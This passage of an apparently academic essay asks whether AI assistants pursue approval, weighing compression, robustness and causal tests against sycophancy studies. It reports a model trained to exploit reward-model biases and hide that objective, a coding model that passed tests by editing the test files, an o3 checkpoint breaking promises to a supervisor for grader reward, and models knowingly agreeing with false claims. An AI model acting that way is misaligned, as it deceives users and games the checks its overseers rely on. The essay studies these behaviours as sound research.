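M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x).

The corresponding sum over goals is M_g(y | x). Orseau and colleagues give the two classes equal prior probability, so Bayes' rule yields

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)).

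Probability is connected to compression because an efficient code needs −log₂ P bits to record an outcome of probability P. If L_d and L_g are the lengths in bits of the device and agent descriptions, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + 2^(L_g − L_d)). Each bit that the agent description saves doubles the odds that the system is an agent. In the ideal version, the prior weight of a device or goal is 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest program that specifies it, so a more complicated goal has a lower prior weight.

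An agent in this framework can make mistakes. It takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The analyst does not know ε and averages over all values from 0 to 1. With two possible answers, one of them best, the probability of a particular record of T answers is

1 / ((T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)),

where T⁺ is the number of best answers and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose which of the T answers those were.

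### The grid experiments

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that they moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In their devices, the next move depends on the last move and the kind of cell in front, which together have 24 combinations. Each of their agents has the goal of reaching one of the four balloons. The table gives the length of each description in nats.

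| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

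The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes the triangle that turns at walls well enough, though the triangle may look as if it wants to avoid them. The triangle that changes its target counts as an agent only because the researchers allowed agents to switch goals. With a fixed goal, the agent description takes 92.1 nats, longer than the device description.

The random path shows a weakness of the method. Describing it as a uniform choice among four directions takes 138.6 nats, less than either entry in the table. The calculation still returns a 92% probability of a device, because it assumes every path comes from a device or an agent in the lists. A high probability therefore means one description is better than the other, and both may be poor. Orseau and colleagues validated the method only on such simple cases and did not check its verdicts against human judgements.

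### The example assistants in bits

The same comparison works for the two example assistants. Suppose ordinary users make right and wrong claims in ten subjects, giving 20 kinds of situation, and the analyst collects 100 answers in each. In every subject, both assistants agree with 90 of every 100 right claims and 60 of every 100 wrong ones.

A simplified calculation uses the principle of minimum description length, which *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) extends from language models to whole AI systems. The principle favours the explanation with the smallest sum of the model's length and the length of the data when described using the model.

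A model's length includes the numbers in it. An analyst who has seen n answers knows a rate only to within about 1/√n, so there is no point in stating it more precisely. Stating it to that precision takes about log₂ √n, or ½ log₂ n, bits. For a rate based on 100 answers this is 3.3 bits, so a table of 20 such rates takes about 66 bits. The device formula that Orseau and colleagues use gives almost the same result, 3.0 bits for a rate of 60% and 3.7 for a rate of 90%.

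A goal that combines approval and accuracy needs two numbers, one for the strength of each. Each number is estimated from all 2,000 answers and takes 5.5 bits, so together they take about 11 bits, 55 fewer than the table. This doesn't count the bits needed to state the goal itself.

However, the goal may predict the answers less accurately than the table, and each inaccuracy makes the data longer. This extra length is the misfit. The goal saves 55 bits, so over 2,000 answers it remains the shorter description if the misfit is below about 0.028 bits per answer. This means the goal's predicted rates can be wrong by about seven percentage points in a typical situation. Chance accounts for roughly a quarter of the allowed misfit, because 20 separate rates will always fit random variation better than two numbers do.

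| Description | Cost of its numbers (bits) | Misfit over 2,000 answers (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 560 | 560 |
| Accuracy is the goal | 5.5 | 428 | 434 |
| Approval is the goal | 5.5 | 183 | 188 |
| Table of 20 rates | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| Approval and accuracy are the goal | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| The user's claim has a fixed weight | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The totals leave out the 1,440 bits that every description needs for the randomness in the answers, and the words that state the goal or rule. Those words matter because the 55-bit saving is only about seven characters of ordinary computer text. An observer who already has a list of 1,000 possible goals can pick one with 10 bits, but an observer who has to define approval from scratch would use up the whole saving.

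Approval alone describes the behaviour poorly. The resulting description is much shorter than the coin toss's but nearly three times as long as the table's.

With more data, a goal must fit the answers more closely to give the shorter description. With 10,000 answers in each situation instead of 100, the goal's saving grows to about 115 bits, but it is spread over a hundred times as many answers, so the permitted misfit falls to less than 0.0006 bits per answer. A developer with millions of conversations will therefore find that a sufficiently detailed table gives a shorter description than almost any goal, unless the goal is almost exactly right or the number of kinds of situation grows with the data.

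### A short rule costs as little as a goal

The most important rival, in the last row of the table, is the rule "give the user's claim a fixed weight, and give your own evidence a fixed weight". With weights of 1.30 and 0.90, this rule reproduces both rates of agreement.

The goal description uses the same equations and numbers, but they stand for the pulls of approval and accuracy. The two descriptions make identical predictions and differ in length only if their words do. If the words are equally long, the formula for the probability that the assistant is an agent returns one half, the value the analyst assumed at the start. The assistants are in the same position as the thermostat.

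The verdict thus depends on which descriptions the analyst includes, even though the assistants' behaviour stays the same. If approval is the only goal and the table is the only device, both assistants are clearly classified as devices. Adding the combined goal classifies them as agents, with a lead of 55 bits. Adding the fixed-weight rule to the devices brings the probability that they are agents back to one half, because compression can distinguish a goal from a long table but not from a short rule.

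The test works better with more varied users. Suppose the 20 kinds of situation come from five subjects, with half the users approving of agreement and half of correction. For the fixed-rule assistant, the rule still takes 11 bits, while the combined goal now has a misfit of about 300 bits. For the approval-seeking assistant, the goal fits exactly at 11 bits, while the rule has a misfit of 214 bits. These decisive margins favour the correct description of each assistant.

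But someone who prefers rules can add an exception: "agree with 60% of wrong claims, or 10% if the user approves of correction". The rule then fits the approval-seeking assistant exactly and needs only one more number, which takes about 5 bits. The odds in favour of the goal fall to about 30 to one, again before counting the words.

The combined goal fits poorly when no user will see the answers. Only its weight on accuracy then matters, and it predicts that the approval-seeking assistant will agree with 71% of right claims and 29% of wrong ones. The assistant agrees with 90% and 10%. Adding 1,000 such answers to the 2,000 gives the goal a misfit of about 94 bits, even after the analyst refits its two weights. A rule with three numbers covers all these cases exactly: the assistant agrees with 90% of right claims, 60% of wrong claims when the reader approves of agreement, and 10% of wrong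 claims otherwise. A more elaborate goal could fit equally well, but it would no longer be shorter than the rule.

The goal would be clearly shorter than the rule if there were many more kinds of user. One user might approve of brevity, another of modesty, and a third of being teased. Each new preference would add an exception to the rule but leave the goal unchanged, as long as the observer already knows what each user approves of. In the grid experiments, the agent description includes the layout of the grid, but the layout doesn't count towards its length. The equivalent for an assistant would be to include what every user likes without counting it.

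### Objections

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that compression fails when a system can behave in only a few ways. If the system decides a single yes-or-no variable, every policy already has a very short description, and no goal can make it shorter. The example assistants come close to this. Without the ten subjects, the table has only two rates, one for right claims and one for wrong claims, and the goal also has two numbers. The goal saved 55 bits only because the table repeated the same two rates for each of the ten subjects.

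Real assistants do far more than agree or disagree. They write long answers on any subject, so a defender of compression can reply that their behaviour should leave as much room for compression as AlphaGo's moves do. But most of the information in a long answer is in its wording, and a wish for approval predicts little of that. The analyst would have to find the goal's contribution as a small difference between two very large numbers. It seems better to grade the answers for agreement across many subjects and kinds of user, which is more work but keeps the comparison meaningful.

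Kenton and colleagues also point out that compression depends only on what a system actually does, so a system may count as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident. Their example is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

A program that replies "You are right" to everything is the assistant equivalent of the rock. With ordinary users, it wins approval every time. Describing 2,000 perfect answers takes 11 bits with the formula for agents, plus a few to name the goal, compared with 133 bits for a table that treats the 20 situations separately. If such tables are the only devices considered, the program is overwhelmingly likely to be an agent.

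The remedy is to include better devices. "Print the same reply every time" also takes about 11 bits and doesn't require the concept of approval, so attributing a goal to the program no longer gives a shorter description. The same remedy helps with the rock, because "it stays where it is" is hardly longer than "it wants to stop the water". This only partly answers the objection, because the result is a tie or a narrow lead for the device, and Kenton and colleagues want a definition under which the rock is plainly not an agent.

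One could also deny that compression is supposed to detect anything inside the system. Orseau and colleagues describe their probability as subjective and say that it depends on the observer's knowledge and biases. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, takes a similar view of agency in general, treating the label "agent" as a form of compression that people choose because it predicts well for their purposes. On this view, a psychologist who knows what users like and an engineer who knows the assistant's weights could reach different verdicts without either being wrong. This position is coherent, but it leaves open whether the assistant itself seeks approval.

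*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises a more general problem. In its setup, an observer knows exactly what a person does in every situation and wants to infer what the person values. Because people are not perfectly rational, the observer has to infer both a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

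Any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. One might hope that simplicity would rule out the silly pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not. Three degenerate pairs are always available:

- an indifferent planner that produces π whatever the reward function is, with a reward of zero for everything
- a greedy planner that takes the best immediate action, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π does
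- an anti-greedy planner that takes the worst immediate action, with the signs of the previous rewards reversed

A short program can construct each of the degenerate planner-reward pairs from the policy π. Every compatible pair must contain enough information to produce π, so none can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. A pair that people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the rewards leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who pursues approval well from someone who hates approval and is bad at avoiding it.

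The indifferent planner is effectively a device, and the greedy planner, whose reward is chosen to fit its behaviour, resembles the trivial attributions that McGregor and colleagues found. Orseau and colleagues note a related difficulty. If the devices include all computer programs, one of them is an interpreter that can run any agent. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of the interpreter to the description, however much evidence accumulates. They suggest also penalising computation time, which weakens this effect, but then everything may look like an agent unless goals have their own penalty.

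Restricting the planner avoids most of the degenerate pairs. Orseau and colleagues do this by assuming that every agent is optimal apart from random errors. But the reversed-sign problem can still arise because they average over every error rate from 0 to 1. When there are only two answers, their method, like MEG, does not distinguish a goal from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann admit that simplicity depends on the programming language, and that some languages would make the reasonable pair the shortest. They claim their result only for languages that can express the basic operations briefly. They also note that people often agree about what others want, and conclude that people must share assumptions that can't come from observation alone. An assistant's training could provide such an assumption. A system trained on human preferences is more likely to pursue approval than to pursue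 disapproval incompetently. But this assumption isn't enough to distinguish pursuing approval from trusting the user too much.

### One goal or 52 habits

A compression test is more informative when a single goal has to account for many behaviours that otherwise have little in common. This might be true of a language model that Samuel Marks and colleagues trained in 2025 to exploit the biases of reward models while concealing that it did so. They had four teams investigate it. A reward model is biased if it tends to score answers highly for a feature that does not make them better. For example, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading openly available reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing or invented content.

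In *open source replication of the auditing game model organism* (2025), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues describe how they rebuilt the model on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which they also released. They first trained it on synthetic documents that described 52 biases, then showed it examples of the behaviour and trained it not to disclose its objective. They kept some of the biases for testing and did not train the model to exploit these directly. They conclude from tests outside the training examples that the model has internalised the objective of pleasing reward models.

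This objective may not be a shorter description than a list of habits. To predict what the model will do from its goal, an observer also needs to know the 52 things the model believes reward models like. A list of 52 habits is no longer than that, and an observer who has it doesn't need the goal. The goal shortens the description only if the observer already knows the contents of the training documents, because one sentence can then replace the whole list.

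The test biases provide better evidence. If the model exploits a bias that appears in the documents but not in the examples, the goal predicts this without a longer description, while the list of habits needs a new entry. Marks and colleagues also found that models that learn from documents what reward models prefer then act on those preferences. A short rule could still explain this, because a model might imitate whatever the documents describe AI systems as doing. To rule this out, the documents would have to describe only what reward models prefer, not how AI systems respond.

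In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of additional weights that makes models report behaviours they have learned. They then tested the rebuilt model with 100 general questions about its behaviour. Its answers disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours with the additional weights (15 that it had learned directly and one from the test set) and two without them. None of its answers stated that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

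These reports resemble a list of habits more than a goal. But the training data for the additional weights contained only one behaviour per model, and the rebuilt model had learned to hide its objective, so the absence of a goal from its reports is weak evidence that it has none. The goal could still be the shortest description of the model's behaviour even if the reports never mention it.

A newer method changes what a model believes about the reward and then tests whether its behaviour changes too. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the automatic grader of the model's code prefers a certain style and users prefer the alternative; in the other, these preferences are reversed. The documents don't describe how models behave, so the copies have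 no behaviour to imitate. The grader and users are given opposite preferences because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it and follow it for their sake.

The researchers measured how much more often a model used a style when the grader preferred it than when the grader's opponent preferred it. They tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where passing the tests earned the reward. The model had learned to pass by editing the test files. In short programming tasks, the researchers looked at whether it built lists in a compact form or with explicit loops. The grader's preference shifted the original model's choices by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating model's by 86. A version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training showed a smaller change, from 2 points to 15.

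A list of habits such as "edit the test file" would need further entries about loops to explain these results, while "do what the grader rewards" covers both. The second description also has to cover the behaviour of checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 taken before any safety training. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise to a supervisor 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% after learning that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed the models' coding style by similar amounts throughout training. A general readiness to believe documents would therefore not explain the grader's growing influence.

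This is the best evidence so far that one goal can describe a model more briefly than its separate habits can, but it concerns graders of code, not users in conversation. Højmark and colleagues also trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to please users. On short programming tasks it sided with users, as expected. On the three other kinds of coding task, it leaned slightly towards the grader when the two disagreed, although less than the original model had. The researchers suspect that the training was too weak to overcome the original model's preference for the grader, and think that such limited training probably produces surface patterns rather than deep preferences. "It wants to please the user" accurately describes what this model was trained to do, but needs a list of exceptions to describe its behaviour.

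## Robustness: is approval reached when conditions change?

To apply the robustness criterion, a tester has to change the conditions in which an assistant normally wins approval, whereas prediction and compression both start from answers it has already given.

### Systems that return to a target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, calls something an optimising system if it tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, even when disturbed on the way. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer by a different path. Similarly, builders who find a wall missing in the morning rebuild it. A satellite does not meet the definition because it does not return to its old orbit after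 a push.

Flint looks at the whole system and does not ask which part of it causes the result. A ball in a valley therefore counts as an optimizing system, since it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes. Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. Flint treats this as a difference of degree, which depends on how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be.

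Philosophers of biology have two older tests, which Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* takes from Ernest Nagel's 1979 work. A system shows persistence if it returns to its course after a disturbance, and plasticity if it finds that course from many starting points. A dung beetle leaving a dung pile with its ball shows both, because it heads away from the pile wherever it starts and obstacles delay it only briefly. It steers by polarised light in the sky, and cannot find its way from the pile when it wears a shield that hides the sky.

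Tests of assistants have an equivalent of the shield. An assistant can steer towards approval only if the conversation contains some sign of what the user likes. If the tester has removed every such sign, the assistant's failure to recover is not evidence that it lacks the goal.

Even simple physical systems can show persistence and plasticity. Babcock and McShea accept that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, and a heated metal bar would qualify too, since its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern. They reserve agency for systems whose guidance comes mainly from inside. A swimmer caught in a rip current and a swimmer escaping from noisy children both move steadily away from the beach, but only the second is acting as an agent in doing so.

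### A stable answer or a stable outcome

Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. An assistant that keeps answering "Canberra" is robust in the usual sense, because its answer is stable, but it loses the user's approval. An assistant that pursued approval would have to vary its answer to keep getting it. Models that resist sycophancy in tests should therefore do badly by this criterion if approval is the target.

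To apply the criterion, a tester first names the target state, for instance that the user reacts favourably to the last answer in the conversation. The tester then disturbs something and measures how much of the lost approval the assistant wins back. A simple score for this is

R = (A_after − A_same) / (A_before − A_same).

A_before is the approval rate before the disturbance, A_after is the rate afterwards, and A_same is the rate the assistant would get afterwards if it repeated its old answers. R is 1 if approval recovers fully and 0 if it doesn't recover at all.

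Both example assistants win approval in 75% of conversations with ordinary users, who approve of agreement. If every user then switches to the opposite claim on a yes-or-no question, repeating the old answer would please only the 25% of users whom the assistant had contradicted. But if both assistants treat the new claim like any other, approval returns to 75%, and R is 1 for both.

The fixed-rule assistant passes because its answers agree with the user's claim, and these users approve of any answer that does. An ordinary user and either assistant together form an optimising system under Flint's definition, as the ball and the valley do.

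A stricter tester could compare the assistant with its old rule instead of its old answers. The user's reversal would then no longer count as a disturbance, because the old rule still gets approval 75% of the time and there is no lost approval to recover. To make the old rule fail, the tester has to change something the rule ignores, such as what users approve of.

### When the user changes sides

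Experiments in which the same user argues for one side and then the other are hard to find. The nearest evidence is in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026). Huang and Zhang gave eleven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 240 short moral stories and asked whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. They then replayed each conversation with one added line from the user and asked again. They also ran a control replay without the added line, because models sometimes change their verdict without any pressure.

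Some of the lines stated the opposite verdict, while others disputed the model's answer without stating a verdict. With only two verdicts available, a user who disputes one presumably prefers the other. If models differed mainly in how strongly they pursued approval, those that changed their verdicts most often after stated opinions should also have done so after disputes. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01 across ten models. The table shows how many percentage points two of the lines added to the rate of changed verdicts in four of the models.

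| Model | User fairly confidently states the opposite verdict | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models ranked consistently across differently worded opinions (0.82) and across differently worded disputes (0.88), so noise does not explain the mismatch between the two rankings. The mismatch counts against the idea that the models share a single wish for approval that varies only in strength. It is not decisive, because a user who doubts an answer may want better reasons for it rather than a different answer. The two rankings were also more similar when Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or no instead of a free reply.

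Models gave way much more on stories they were already undecided about. When the user stated the opposite verdict, Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on its ten most evenly balanced stories, compared with 25.5 overall. We would expect this if the model gave the user's claim a fixed weight, because the same push shifts a balanced judgement more easily than a lopsided one, but we would expect it equally if the model were aiming for both approval and accuracy.

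The experiment also shows how a tester could mistake a model's return to its own opinion for recovery of approval. In some replays, the model's earlier answer was one it had given in only a minority of trials. Nine of ten models then tended to return to their usual verdict, almost regardless of what the user said. If that verdict matches the user's, the model appears to be winning back approval.

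### Pushback over many turns

Most sycophancy tests stop after one or two objections. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) continued for up to 25 turns, with a language model playing a mistaken user who never gives in and answers each reply with a new challenge. The opening question rested on a false belief in 100 conversations and on a stereotype in another 100. A conversation counted as a collapse if the tested model asserted the user's belief in its own voice as generally true.

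| Model | Collapsed over a false belief by turn 5 / turn 25 | Collapsed over a stereotype by turn 5 / turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% / 97% | 41% / 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% / 92% | 30% / 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% / 74% | 9% / 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% / 65% | 0% / 20% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of questions that the model did not answer correctly at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also acted as the judge, which may have affected its own results.

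A fixed rule can also produce a rise, so the rise need not reflect a growing effort to please. Suppose that each time a contradicted user repeats the claim, the example assistants decide again with the usual probabilities, and that they stick to any agreement they reach. Approval then climbs from 75% to 91.5% after one repetition and to 96.8% after two, for both assistants. The real models gave way more slowly than a constant chance per turn would imply, evidently because their answers to some questions are harder to change than others. Claude Sonnet 5 had given way 42% of the time after five turns. A constant chance per turn would have raised this to about 93% after 25 turns, but the actual figure was 74%.

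Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and in 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed, this reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that they detect metal, but at turn 12 it collapsed and agreed with the user. In its reasoning, it had labelled agreement a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

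Tang and colleagues conclude that the model chooses to please the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad hold that a sycophantic model gives the user's word too much weight as evidence, but cases like this are hard to reconcile with that view because the model's belief does not seem to have changed. Emotional appeals are also hard to reconcile with it, because they offer no evidence about traffic lights, yet the model weakened its position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, a higher rate than for any other kind of tactic. However, the simulated user chose its tactics to suit the conversation, so this is only a correlation.

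A habit of yielding to persistence would explain the collapses just as well as a wish for approval would. The simulated user never expresses approval, and the conversation ends when the model collapses, so the experiment does not show whether giving in earns approval.

Longer pressure does not always produce more agreement. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, a 2026 study of three models, several rounds of stated opinions produced more sycophancy than one round. But *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, found less sycophancy in the models' reasoning under multi-turn pressure on all but one dataset.

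Some multi-turn tests give the model few clues about how to win the user's approval. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of five-turn dialogues that measures when a model first abandons its position and how often it changes sides. According to *FIGS* (2026), the user in SYCON-Bench's debate setting repeats one generic disagreement and never makes a claim that the model could endorse or praise, so an assistant that wanted this user's approval would have to guess how to get it.

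### Blocking one way to please

Someone who wants to be liked but cannot honestly agree may offer a compliment instead. If an assistant made similar substitutions, that would be good evidence that it had one goal and several means of reaching it. If its behaviors were separate habits, there would be no reason for one to grow stronger when another was blocked.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* comes closest to testing this. The researchers studied agreement with false claims, agreement with true claims, and exaggerated praise of the user. They used simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual questions, all limited to items the model could answer correctly. They independently varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply contained praise. In one example, a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and agrees.

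A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers. For each behaviour, the researchers took the average state for replies that showed it and subtracted the average for replies that did not. The result is a direction w, which they used to steer the model by changing its state h at a given layer:

h′ = h + αw.

A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. In the early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction's similarity to each of the other two stayed below 0.2 throughout.

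The next table shows the average change in the steered behaviour, then the average of the larger change in the other two behaviours. All figures are absolute values in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Steered behaviour | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 16.63 / 1.02 | 10.40 / 1.51 | 7.09 / 0.55 |
| Agreement with true claims | 8.67 / 0.40 | 4.13 / 0.24 | 7.55 / 2.20 |
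| Praise | 9.34 / 0.42 | 3.86 / 0.00 | 38.75 / 7.89 |

Steering either agreement or praise hardly affected the other, with Llama 3.1 8B as a partial exception. Steering still changed the two behaviours separately on harder questions, where Qwen3-30B endorsed the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time without steering. In SYCON-Bench, strengthening agreement with false claims made the same model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average but did not change its praise.

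If agreement and praise were two means to approval, a model that lost one should have used more of the other. The researchers weakened only agreement with true claims. They could only strengthen agreement with claims the models knew to be false, because the models almost never agreed with these without steering, and they strengthened praise as well. Agreement with true claims also pleases users, but Qwen3-30B did not make up for its loss with more praise or more agreement with false claims. This is some evidence that the model does not pursue a single goal. The strengthening tests add little, because a model that already praises people rarely cannot praise them much less when it agrees with them more.

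Steering may also have removed a motive along with the means. Flint notes that a robot moving a vase can cope if someone shifts the vase, but a tiny change to the robot's own code can disable it or give it a different goal. Steering likewise changes the model itself. If the direction for agreement carries a wish to please people by agreeing with them, weakening it removes the reason to compensate. Losing a general wish to please should have reduced praise too, which did not happen, but a wish limited to agreement could disappear without affecting praise. Timing is another difficulty, because praise often comes before the answer, when the model has not yet written anything the user might dislike.

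It would be better to leave the model unchanged and block agreement from outside, for example by telling the assistant that a fact-checker will delete any endorsement of a false claim. For the example assistants, this would cut approval from 75% to 45%, because only agreement with true claims would still reach the user. If these users also liked praise, an assistant whose goal is approval should use praise to regain some of the lost 30 points, while the fixed-rule assistant would have no reason to. The approval-seeking assistant might or might not use praise this way, since the conditions that define it concern only agreement.

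### Adding turns, memory and tools

Memory would let an assistant use what has pleased a user before, and planning would let it compare ways of pleasing them. Both should help an assistant that pursues approval more than one that follows a fixed rule. Scaffolding is the software that lets a language model plan, use tools and work through many steps. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tests only the repeated exchanges that scaffolded systems involve, without tools, planning or lasting memory, so it does not test whether memory and planning have this effect.

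Six older models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was truthful or deceptive. Half of the reviews were truthful. In the baseline condition, the model answered once. In the others, it answered again after the user asked "Are you sure?", said it was wrong and asserted the opposite, or had it list three reasons for and three against its verdict.

The models changed 4% to 11% of their verdicts after "Are you sure?" and 15.5% to 34% after a contradiction. After a contradiction, the models changed an average of 19.4% of verdicts from right to wrong and about 6% from wrong to right. Jittham reports that mean accuracy fell 6.3 percentage points and concludes that more turns and more chances to reconsider amplify sycophancy.

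These figures are inconsistent. Losing 19.4% and gaining 6% should lower accuracy by about 13 points, twice the reported fall. The results for GPT-4.1 are even stranger. It called 92.5% of the reviews truthful in the baseline condition, which leaves only 15 verdicts that could change to "truthful". If it gave the same first answers in the condition where the user contradicted it, at least 16 of the 31 reported changes must have been away from "truthful", and the share of "truthful" verdicts should have fallen, but Jittham's table shows it rising to 96.5%.

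That share is also the study's main measure of sycophancy. It is a poor measure because the user argues for "deceptive" whenever the model has said "truthful". The share rose by about six points on average even when the models only listed reasons and no user had expressed an opinion.

The remaining finding is that a bare request to reconsider changes some verdicts. The rate varies widely between experiments, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which it averaged 46% across ten models and seven tasks. To find out whether memory helps an assistant pursue approval, a tester would have to compare how much approval an assistant with memory and one without it regain from the same displeased users.

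### What a robust approval-seeker would have to know

Suppose an assistant won approval under every disturbance a tester could devise. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that this kind of success requires knowledge of causes. In their setting, an agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision. A utility function scores the decision together with the state of the environment. A tester may alter any variable in the environment, for instance by fixing its value, and may also choose between alterations at random with set probabilities. The agent knows which alteration the tester has made. Its regret is how far its average utility falls short of the best possible.

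According to the theorem, if an agent has no regret, then in almost all tasks someone who knows its policy after every such alteration can reconstruct the causal diagram of everything that influences the utility, with all its probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. The agent must therefore have learned a causal model in the sense that its policy contains this information, though the agent need not store a diagram anywhere.

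The proof works by finding the points at which the best decision changes. In an invented example, some users who make a wrong claim look up the answer afterwards. Users who don't look it up always approve of agreement, and approve of correction 20% of the time. Users who do look it up never approve of agreement, and approve of correction 80% of the time. A tester arranges for users to look up the answer with probability q. Agreement then wins approval with probability 1 − q and correction with probability 0.2(1 − q) + 0.8q, so an assistant with no regret switches from agreement to correction at q = 1/2. If users who looked up the answer approved of correction only 40% of the time, it would switch at q = 2/3. The tester can therefore learn something about users' reactions from the switching point. By altering other variables, the tester could also discover what makes users look things up.

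An assistant that reliably won approval would therefore need information about which claims are wrong, when users check them and how users react to what they find. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and symptoms. The fixed-rule assistant needs no information about users' reactions, and a tester could learn nothing about those reactions from its answers.

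The theorem applies only when the best decision depends on the environment. With ordinary users, a program that prints "You are right" has no regret and needs no causal model. The theorem also excludes decisions that affect the utility by changing the environment, such as putting the user in a good mood to win approval. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because they excluded them mainly to simplify their proofs. A larger obstacle in practice is that the theorem requires altering everything that influences approval, and the pushback experiments vary little besides what the user says.

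The theorem implies that an assistant needs a causal model of users to win approval under all these conditions, but an assistant can have such a model without pursuing approval. Richens and Everitt also show that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function over the same variables. An assistant that knew exactly what pleases people could use this knowledge to flatter them or to choose the kindest way to tell them they are wrong.

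## Testing the deployed assistant for causal adaptation

An assistant can keep winning approval without doing anything to secure it, as the fixed-rule assistant does when users change sides. A causal definition of agency is therefore based on what the answers depend on. Kenton and colleagues call a system an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions began to affect the world differently. In one of their examples, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price. The firm has to know this because even an agent will carry on as before if it is unaware of a change.

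Any assistant's answers influence how users feel, but that influence may be incidental, like the weather's. Kenton and colleagues propose adaptation as a test of whether a system is trying to bring about such an effect.

### Mechanisms, decisions and utilities

An ordinary causal diagram shows which variables affect which. Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. They illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the chance of slipping, for its reward the chance that the cheese is on the right, and for its choice its decision rule.

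Going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. The mouse would do better to go left if the cheese were usually there, or if the ice made it slip more than half the time. So if the mouse wants cheese, its decision rule will depend on both of the other mechanisms.

A mechanism intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes, in a way the system under test can adapt to. Changing the odds of where the cheese is for many trials in a row counts, because the mouse can learn the new odds from experience, but moving the cheese once without the mouse knowing does not.

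The mouse adapts to the ice as well as to the cheese, but it only wants the cheese. Kenton and colleagues capture this difference with the notion of a terminal edge. An outcome's mechanism has a terminal edge to a decision rule if two conditions hold:

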